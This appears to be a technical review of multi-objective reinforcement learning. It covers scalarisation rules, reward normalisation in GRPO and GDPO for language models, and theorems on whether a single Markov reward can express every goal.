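Some trials still failed, probably because the agent's estimates changed during learning and it switched between the two actions in B. To test this, Vamplew and colleagues lowered the first component of the second action in B by 0.0001. Almost every trial then succeeded, even with random tie-breaking. This suggests that a very small difference between the actions can remove the problem in tiny tasks, where an agent can learn values very precisely. Agents that use neural networks have noisier estimates and may keep switching between nearly equal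 actions, but these experiments did not test such agents.

When rewards are random, breaking ties consistently does not help. If a single action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) by chance, its average outcome still has a utility of 5, although each possible outcome has a utility of 9. An agent meant to maximise the average utility of outcomes chose the wrong action in all but one of the trials with learning rates up to 0.7. Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing the distribution of outcomes instead of their average, so that the agent can calculate the utility of each outcome before averaging.

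### When the estimates are too high

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values. If it overestimates every action by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but other scalarisation rules may not. Vamplew and colleagues tested this with ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, four of which a weighted sum can select. They drew 1,000 random settings for each rule, added the same error to all the values, and counted the wrong choices.

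The weighted sum made no mistakes, but thresholded ordering made many even when the error in the agent's estimates was tiny, and almost all its choices were wrong as the error grew. For example, suppose the submarine should take at most 13 moves and otherwise collect as much treasure as possible. A policy that collects treasure worth 18.5 in 14 moves breaks the limit and ranks eighth. If the agent overestimates both objectives by 2.5, the policy appears to meet the limit and ranks first.

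The Tchebycheff rule made fewer mistakes than thresholded ordering, and its mistakes lost less utility. When the errors varied between policies and objectives, all three rules made mistakes. The Tchebycheff rule then chose wrongly more often than the weighted sum, but for larger errors it lost slightly less utility relative to the worst possible choice.

### Larger problems

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested learning on less regular fronts with *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark of 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. The agent is a single neural network that takes the user's weights as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when those weights change.

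*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) compares weighted sums, the ordinary Tchebycheff rule, a smoothed version of that rule and a fourth method. The smoothed version gave the most reliable hypervolume on strongly non-convex fronts, but the paper gives no figures for this comparison. The amount of smoothing is adjustable, and the paper notes that with very heavy smoothing the rule approaches a weighted sum, so an engineer can choose a setting between the ordinary rule and a weighted sum.

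With smoothing, the agent reached 100% of the best possible hypervolume on the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front, but only 28% and 30% on two of the hardest problems, which have broken, non-convex fronts. Three other methods did worse on both, but results varied so much between the five runs that the rankings are uncertain. The methods also differ in more than their scalarisation, so scalarisation alone may not explain the differences in their results.

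Agents can struggle with objectives that give no reward until production passes a threshold. If the threshold is five units, the agent should make either more than five or none. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent often made a few units, which used up resources without producing any reward. A rule that correctly ranks the finished policies doesn't necessarily help the agent get past such a threshold during training.

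On a simulated running robot, Chen and colleagues trained the same method with a weighted sum and with what they call a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. The weighted sum gave a higher utility and a larger hypervolume, 1.24 × 10⁸ against 1.00 × 10⁸ for the smoothed Tchebycheff rule. But the formula they print for the second rule is a soft maximum, which rewards the objective furthest ahead instead of the one furthest behind. Unless this is a misprint, the comparison provides little evidence about the Tchebycheff rule.

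Ambadkar and colleagues kept the weighted sum but changed when to apply it. Their agent learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. Suppose an action has an advantage of +3 on speed and −2 on energy. With equal weights of 0.5, these become +1.5 and −1, which add up to only 0.5 even though their sizes total 2.5. In their experiments, adding the advantages early removed 60–65% of the total size.

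A user with equal weights should care only slightly about such an action, so cancellation isn't a mistake in itself. But the training algorithm clips advantages, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Ambadkar and colleagues clip the signal for each objective separately and then apply the weights, so a large signal on one objective is less likely to overwhelm the others. If the separate signals weren't clipped or otherwise processed, it would make no difference when the weights were applied.

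The method reached a hypervolume of 2.88 × 10⁵ on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 1.17 × 10⁵ for the next best method. On a simulated humanoid, it reached 4.03 × 10⁵, compared with 2.08 × 10⁵. The method applies the weights late and also encourages the network to behave differently for different weights. Removing either part made the results worse, so late weighting explains only some of the improvement. The method still used a weighted sum rather than a nonlinear utility, which suggests that poor training, not the limits of weighted sums, held the earlier methods back.

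### Seven rules for a language model

Developers often train language models on several rewards, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and length. The model receives a score after it finishes an answer, so developers can apply a nonlinear utility to the whole answer without dividing that utility among the steps.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compared seven rules for combining scores on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams trained a separate scoring model for each principle, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of pairs of answers on that principle. The seven rules were a weighted sum, the lowest score, a softened version of the lowest score, a low quantile, the median, the product, and an average with a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

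All seven scalarisation rules produced better models than a single score for overall quality did, as rated by GPT-4-Turbo. But Williams found the differences between the rules "indistinguishable from noise". This comparison used only GPT-2-medium, a small, old model. For the larger Llama-2-7b, human judges also preferred the version trained on separate principles to the one trained on a single score.

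One possible reason is that many of the scores rise and fall together. If one answer is better than another on every principle, any strictly increasing rule ranks it higher. Williams found fairly strong correlations between some principles. Sycophancy was an exception. A weighted sum fitted to human preferences gave a negative weight to avoiding sycophancy, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. With separate scores, a developer can change that weight without collecting new feedback.

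Similar results appear outside reinforcement learning. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) reports that four scalarisations reached the same front quality in a search for good designs with generative models. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a two-objective search for better software around AI agents. On one benchmark, only two candidates were undominated in early rounds, and by the last round a single candidate was best on both objectives, so every strictly increasing scalarisation would choose it.

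### How normalising can erase a difference

When objectives conflict, how a training algorithm rescales the rewards can matter as much as the rule for combining them. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a language model writes several answers to the same question. To calculate each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

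When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for following the required format.

1. On one question, the first answer earns no points and the second earns one. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.
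2. On another question, the first answer again earns nothing, but the second earns both points. The average is 1 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

The second question should arguably give a stronger signal, because the better answer met both objectives. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. This would also happen with a single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2, so the problem doesn't only arise with several objectives.

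GDPO, which Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. On the first question, only one reward differs between the answers, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On the second, both rewards differ and each contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

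Adding the rewards first also loses information about which objective an answer met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same weighted sum. Suppose four answers earn (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for correctness and format. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each of the two well-formatted answers, because correctness is rarer in this group.

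Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. If correctness and format are equally valuable, those three answers should count equally, as they do under GRPO. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which in effect changes the weights from question to question.

GDPO can lose information too. If three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, their normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. With equal weights these cancel, so every answer gets an advantage of zero, as under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in this case.

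Separate normalisation is more clearly useful when rewards have different scales. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum even if the developer gave the others substantial weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the rest. Its method adjusts each reward according to its variance so that all contribute evenly, and it outperformed GRPO in translation, instruction following and simple one-step choice problems.

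### Measured effects

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a language model has to choose the right software tool and format the request correctly. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
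| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This restores the difference between the two questions in the earlier example, which would then give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, the model never learned the format (0% correct), although its accuracy was close to GRPO's. Preserving more differences in the signal is therefore not enough to make training work.

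The mathematics experiments used three models, trained with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each was tested on five sets of problems, giving 15 comparisons between GDPO and GRPO. GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one.

With three rewards for writing code, models trained with GDPO produced buggy programs and overlong answers less often than those trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, and passed almost the same share of tests. On one benchmark, 18.8% of programs had bugs with GDPO and 20.3% with GRPO, while the pass rates were 67.8% and 68.1%.

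Separate normalisation has also worked for an image generator. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used one reward for following the prompt faithfully and another for PickScore, a measure of image quality. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on faithfulness alone raised it by only 6.8%, so adding the PickScore reward seems to have improved faithfulness.

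### Changing the weights or changing the rule

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. A developer who cares more about accuracy might lower the weight on length. When Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

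They attribute this to the length objective being much easier than correctness. GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the weight. If two answers are both wrong and only one is short, their rewards are w and 0, where w is the weight on length. After normalisation, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 for any positive w, so lowering the weight has no effect on such a question.

Other researchers change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them to the stage of training because some rewards stop improving before others. In its example, correctness levels off early while format keeps changing, the reverse of what happened with correctness and length. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss non-convex parts of the front. This may be true of what a particular network can learn, but Lu and colleagues showed that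 when an agent can use any randomised policy, the front of achievable average outcomes has no non-convex parts.

Liu and colleagues had more success by changing how the rewards combine. In an equally weighted sum, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one, so they gave the point for length only to correct answers. Every wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct one scores 1 and a short correct one scores 2. This reward is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length, because brevity adds a point only when the answer is correct.

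The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

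Changing the rule raised GRPO's accuracy by about as much as switching to GDPO did. Only the two changes together beat the original model's accuracy, and they still cut the share of overlong answers from 86% to 12%. The test has 30 questions, so three percentage points is about one question. On the other four sets of problems, the new rule made GDPO more accurate on two, slightly less accurate on one and equally accurate on one. On all five sets, more of GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit under the new rule.

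## Could a single scalar reward express every goal anyway?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number, which the agent receives at each step. If Sutton is right, a single number could capture the goal of a council torn between travel time and pollution, even if the council hasn't found it yet. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022) that Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after their 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning.

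The hypothesis is hard to prove or refute as worded because "goal" can mean many things. Researchers have made the hypothesis precise in several ways, and whether it holds depends on which version they choose.

### The case for one number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) claim that intelligence itself can arise from pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough environment. The reward hypothesis is a related but different claim about which goals a reward can represent. In their view, a squirrel that maximises food needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves, but it doesn't need a separate reward for each ability.

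"Reward Is Enough" draws its best evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and found the results hard to combine. AlphaZero learned to balance them because each affects the chance of winning. So an agent with one reward can make sophisticated trade-offs. But everyone agrees that the aim in Go is to win, and territory matters only as a means to that. Travel time and clean air don't obviously serve some further aim in this way.

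Silver and colleagues say little about cases like that. They say a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities. A person can also supply the reward by rating what the agent does, so nobody has to write the goal down. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and warn that solutions to special problems usually don't generalise.

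They don't require a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action (and sometimes the next state). In their model, what the agent observes at each step, including the reward, may depend on everything that has happened so far. A proof that no Markov reward can express a particular goal therefore doesn't refute them by itself.

Even a Markov reward is always enough if "goal" means following a particular deterministic stationary policy. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that this definition makes the question trivial. The definition also has little practical use, since the designer must already know the right policy.

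### The reply

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answer Silver and colleagues with several arguments. The theoretical one starts from the limits of weighted sums and the fact that no scalar utility can represent a strict priority among objectives across all possible outcomes. They also argue that vector rewards, not scalar ones, are the more general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry and a method for vectors therefore covers scalars, but not the reverse. Silver and colleagues could reply that the extra entries add nothing if every vector problem has an equivalent scalar one. The expressivity theorems below address whether such an equivalent always exists.

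Of the abilities that Silver and colleagues list, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even basic language. But they argue that perception involves a trade-off between the time and effort of looking and the harm from being wrong, and that a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing their trust. These examples don't seem to need a vector reward. A squirrel that stops to look for hawks eats less now but lives to eat more later, and a speaker who loses an ally may lose future rewards too.

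The argument about generalisation is stronger. An agent trained on a single weighted sum of rewards needs more training when the weights change, because it received only the total, not the separate rewards. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley grant that it could still keep what it had learned about how its actions change the world.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. They find no brain chemical that could serve as an overall reward. Dopamine, the usual candidate, mostly signals that a reward was better than expected. One brain region may value different rewards on something like a common scale, but their relative values change, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

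A scalar reward can still express goals whose relative weights change. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but points out that having many drives doesn't refute it, because the state can include whatever determines the weights. For example, a hungry squirrel and a full one are in different states, so a single reward function can give a higher reward for a nut when the squirrel is hungry.

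Vamplew and colleagues think it conceivable that a scalar agent could develop separate internal objectives by itself, as animals did through evolution, but they consider it more practical to build the objectives in. This is an engineering reason to prefer vector rewards, and it does not rule out the hypothesis in principle.

Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for every round pebble it collects, and that learns about tides, invents tools and founds a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They would give an agent separate objectives for safety and ethics, and have people review its behaviour and adjust the trade-offs. If a parrot got loose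 in an automated factory, for instance, the agent might recognise that nobody had told it how to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products, and shut down or ask what to do.

Separating objectives doesn't remove the danger alone. A vector that leaves out the parrot is no safer than a scalar that does, and a designer can subtract a penalty for harming animals from a scalar reward. But separate objectives let people see the trade-off and correct it. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley offer some practical support for this from their work on avoiding side effects, where single-objective agents were sometimes much harder to tune to behave safely. They also acknowledge that multi-objective methods were less developed, accounting for under 1% of reinforcement learning research in 2022.

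### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate what a designer wants from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. They prove that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express.

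One of their examples translates easily to the transport operator. The operator chooses a full or a reduced timetable every morning and every evening, and wants the evening's timetable to differ from the morning's. Two deterministic stationary policies are acceptable: full then reduced, and reduced then full. Under a Markov reward, the value of a policy is the total from its mornings plus the total from its evenings, and neither total depends on the other choice. Therefore

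V(full, reduced) + V(reduced, full) = V(full, full) + V(reduced, reduced)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward works, even if the two acceptable policies are allowed to have different values. The same difficulty arises when an agent should cross a grid by always moving in one direction, no matter which.

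To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals are not random sets of policies, so these shares are a poor guide to how often a designer's goal will have no suitable reward.

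A designer can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues, based on linear programming, to either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The answer applies to the environments the designer has specified. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether vector rewards do better. Miura also starts from sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies, but a policy now counts as acceptable if its expected return reaches a fixed minimum in every entry of the vector. For the operator's goal, suppose a reduced timetable earns (1, −1) and a full one earns (0, 0), with γ = 0.9 and minimums of 2 and −8.

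| Morning, evening | First entry | Second entry | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 0 | 0 | No |
| Full, reduced | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Reduced, full | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Reduced, reduced | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that this is always possible for deterministic stationary policies, provided no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The vector may need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies, though often fewer are enough.

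In this example the second entry is the first with its sign changed, so the vector carries no more information than a single number. The goal becomes expressible because the operator can require that number to lie between 2 and 8, whereas an ordinary agent maximizes it. The method still cannot separate some unacceptable policies from acceptable ones. An operator who tosses a fair coin every morning and every evening gets different timetables for the two periods only half the time, but on average uses each timetable in each period as often as someone who picks one of the two acceptable policies at random. Miura's general condition implies that no vector of Markov rewards with minimums can accept both acceptable policies and reject the coin-tosser's.

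### Why only weighted sums reduce to a Markov reward

Skalse and Abate define a goal as a complete ranking of all stationary policies, including randomised ones, rather than just a set of good policies. The ranking depends only on each policy's expected return on each objective. They prove that a scalar Markov reward on the same states and actions can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns.

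The proof uses the discounted frequencies that planners use in linear programs. The frequency of an action in a state is the discounted number of steps the agent spends taking that action there. Under any Markov reward, a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency times its reward. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies add up to 10. If a policy spends 6 of these discounted steps on an action that earns 1 and 4 on an action that earns 3, its return is 6 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 18. The return is linear in the frequencies, so a policy whose frequencies are halfway between those of two other policies has a return halfway between theirs.

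The return on each objective is linear in the same frequencies. Suppose some scalar reward reproduces the user's ranking. Two policies with equal returns on every objective must tie in the ranking, so their scalar returns must also be equal. Any change in the frequencies that leaves the return on every objective unchanged therefore leaves the scalar return unchanged. By a standard result in linear algebra, the scalar return must then be a weighted sum of the returns on the objectives.

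This argument requires a policy whose frequencies can shift slightly in every possible direction. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability meets this requirement. Skalse and Abate rely on the stronger claim that the set of achievable frequencies is open (contains none of its edge points). That claim is false because the frequencies of deterministic policies lie on the set's edge, but their proof works without it.

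The earlier transport policies illustrate the theorem. Under the minimum rule, Express scores 3, Green scores 4, and a fair coin toss between them scores 5, because its average outcome is (6, 5). Any Markov reward would score the coin toss halfway between Express and Green, so it could not rank the coin toss above both. Skalse and Abate derive similar results for strict priority, for constraints, and for counting how many objectives reach a threshold. The exceptions are cases where the rule hardly matters, such as a minimum rule when the same objective is always the lowest.

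Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one, because in a complex problem the agent will rarely find the best policy. A scalar reward can express more goals if the designer cares only about the best policy. For example, when the first objective has strict priority and there are finitely many policies to compare, a small enough weight on the second objective selects the best policy, even if it ranks some of the others wrongly.

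Skalse and Abate titled a 2022 workshop version of this work *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The theorem about weighted sums doesn't on its own show that the hypothesis is false, because Sutton's wording doesn't require a Markov reward.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, so a goal may depend on everything the agent has observed and done. Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility, and each excludes some multi-objective goals.

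Completeness requires that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Pareto dominance doesn't settle how Express compares with Green, so a council that uses only Pareto dominance doesn't yet have a goal in this sense.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. A group's preferences can easily form a cycle, though one person's may seldom do so. Suppose one council member ranks Express above Green above Hybrid, another ranks Green above Hybrid above Express, and a third ranks Hybrid above Express above Green. A majority then prefers Express to Green, Green to Hybrid, and Hybrid to Express. No scalar reward can fit such a cycle, because the differences in reward around any loop add up to zero. A vector reward with a single utility function would also fail, since it too gives every option one score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*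 (2026) analyses this problem for reward models that learn from the pooled preferences of many people.

Independence requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still do when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. Constraints on averages break this rule. If the operator must avoid at least 5 units of pollution on average, Green (4, 7) ranks above Express (8, 3), which misses the minimum. But if a coin toss might replace the operator's choice with Green, choosing Green still gives (4, 7), while choosing Express gives an average of (6, 5). That meets the minimum and saves more time, so the operator should now choose Express. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example.

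Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For a company that puts profit strictly before the environment, no such gamble exists. For example, A could be a profit of 1 with no environmental benefit, B an environmental benefit with no profit, and C neither. Any chance of A, however small, makes the gamble better than B, because its expected profit is above zero and B's is zero. With no chance of A, the gamble is C, which is worse than B.

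If a goal satisfies these four axioms, some utility function u over histories represents it. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u, so the rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. The reward hypothesis is then true, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step t to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t. The goal of alternating timetables breaks this axiom. After a full morning the operator prefers a reduced evening, and after a reduced morning a full one. So adding a different morning reverses the preference between the evenings, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do. The five axioms together hold exactly when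 there is a Markov reward r with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

| Work | What counts as a goal | Kind of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | A set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or trajectories | Scalar, Markov | Some goals of each kind have no such reward |
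| Miura | Sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies | Vector, Markov, with a minimum for each entry | Always possible for deterministic policies that behave differently |
| Skalse and Abate | A ranking of all policies by their returns on several objectives | Scalar, Markov | Possible only for weighted sums |
| Bowling and colleagues | A preference between distributions over histories | Scalar, Markov | Possible exactly when five axioms hold |

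An operator with a legal limit on average pollution has good reason to let clean days offset dirty ones, even though this preference breaks the axioms. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that any such preference is irrational and not a proper goal, but that is more plausible for a single person whose preferences form a cycle. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward is forcing the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences in a language. Two different reward functions can have the same meaning if they produce the same preferences, and there may be preferences that no reward function can express.

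### Storing the past in the state

The usual solution is to add information about the past to the state. If the evening's state includes the morning's timetable, a Markov reward can solve the operator's problem by giving a reward of 1 whenever the evening's timetable differs from the morning's.

The same method works when the user applies a utility function to each outcome and then averages. The state needs only the running total on each objective, and the reward at each step is the increase in utility:

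reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before the step)

Under the minimum rule without discounting, the reward at each step is the increase in the agent's lowest total. An agent that earns (5, 0) and then (0, 5) gets rewards of 0 and then 5, because its lowest total is 0 after the first step and 5 after the second. An agent that earns (3, 3) and then (4, 4) gets 3 and then 4. The rewards sum to 5 for the first agent and 7 for the second, which are the utilities of their final totals. With discounting, the state must also include the time so that the reward can cancel the agent's discount.

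Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a cruder version, in which the agent receives no reward until the end of the run, when it receives the utility of the totals. They object that such rare feedback slows learning. Rewarding the increase in utility at every step avoids part of this problem, and it can cancel an earlier reward if a total later drops below a threshold. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent that carries the totals in its state is already tracking every objective, so it might as well learn from the separate rewards directly.

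The drawback is a much larger set of states, as in the timetable problem, and each further objective multiplies the number of states again. Some researchers accept this drawback. Abel and Ho point to work from 2025 by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock-augmented" decisions, which can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

Storing running totals in the state also resolves a disagreement about risk. A cautious user may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Silver and colleagues say a scalar reward can represent such preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't turn an existing return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities if γ is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where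 each state can be reached in only one way and so records the whole past, but object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail. Running totals avoid that requirement because they can be computed from the original rewards alone. The claim by Silver and colleagues therefore holds if the state includes the totals, but not in general without them.

When the user applies the utility to the average outcome, a scalar reward can fail even if it depends on the whole history. Suppose one policy always earns (10, 0), another always earns (0, 10), and the user wants to maximise the lower of the two averages. Each policy scores 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss averages (5, 5) and scores 5. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley likewise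 note that an agent that receives only scalar rewards can't optimise the utility of the average.

Memory doesn't help because a reward can depend only on what happened in the run, whereas the coin toss is good because of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Storing totals does work if each policy has only one possible outcome, because that outcome is then also the average. With equal weights, a scalar reward can give the coin toss the same score as the two policies, but then the agent has no reason to toss the coin.

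Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, which depends on what could have happened. For example, the instruction "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a return possible, but not to actually return. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But no single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually starts without such a list.

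The distinction between outcomes and averages also matters for the biological argument. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that some drives resist a scalar reward because they work as minimum requirements, which break the independence axiom. A minimum does break the axiom if it applies to the average over many possible lives, but not if it applies within each life. For example, an animal that must get enough water every day of its life can maximise the probability of doing so. That probability is an ordinary expected utility, so a scalar reward can express the goal as long as the animal's state includes a memory of whether it has missed a day.

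### When objectives have different discount factors

So far every objective has had the same discount factor. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that when the discount factors differ, even a plain sum of the objectives may have no nearly optimal stationary policy. A scalar Markov reward on the original states can therefore fail to express that sum.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions. Each day a person either plays, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the discounted totals for play and work.

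| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that, which is worth 3.20. Today's play is worth 0.5 against 0.3 for work, but tomorrow's play, valued today, is worth only 0.25 against 0.27. A stationary policy can't follow this plan because it plays with the same probability q every day. Its value is q + 3(1 − q), which is at most 3.00, so every stationary policy falls at least 0.20 short.

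If the person makes a new plan every morning, each plan starts with a day of play, so the work never begins. The result is the worst of the four plans. Pitis calls this the "Procrastinator's Peril".

Pitis then proves that the problem is general. The combined preference should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, give every objective some influence, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. It should also be consistent over time, so that tomorrow's choice agrees with today's plan for tomorrow. No preference that depends only on the present state can meet all these conditions for every combination of discount factors. If two plans are equally good for work but differ in play, the combined preference between them depends only on play, so it must discount at 0.5, but if they differ only in work, it must discount at 0.9. When the discount factors are equal, this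 conflict disappears and a weighted sum works.

This result makes one of the biological arguments more precise. Vamplew and colleagues claim that a single reward can't combine pain and hunger because pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. A scalar reward can account for that urgency by penalising pain more heavily, but it would be an obstacle if the animal discounted future pain and future hunger at different rates.

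Enlarging the state works here too, and takes less storage than keeping running totals. Pitis multiplies the weight of each objective by its own discount factor after every step, and stores one extra number per objective. After a day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so playing is worth 0.25 and working 0.27, and the person goes to work as planned. When the discount factors are fixed, as they are here, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so it is enough to add the number of days to the state.

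But with a clock, the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis regards this as unfair if the later days belong to other people, such as future generations, or if preferences change. As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of earlier weights. In a test where the person gradually comes to value a day of play every ten days, one setting leads the agent to play once, work for 50 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan has a value of 3.198, compared with 3.200 for working forever after the first day. Without any influence from earlier weights, the agent plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635.
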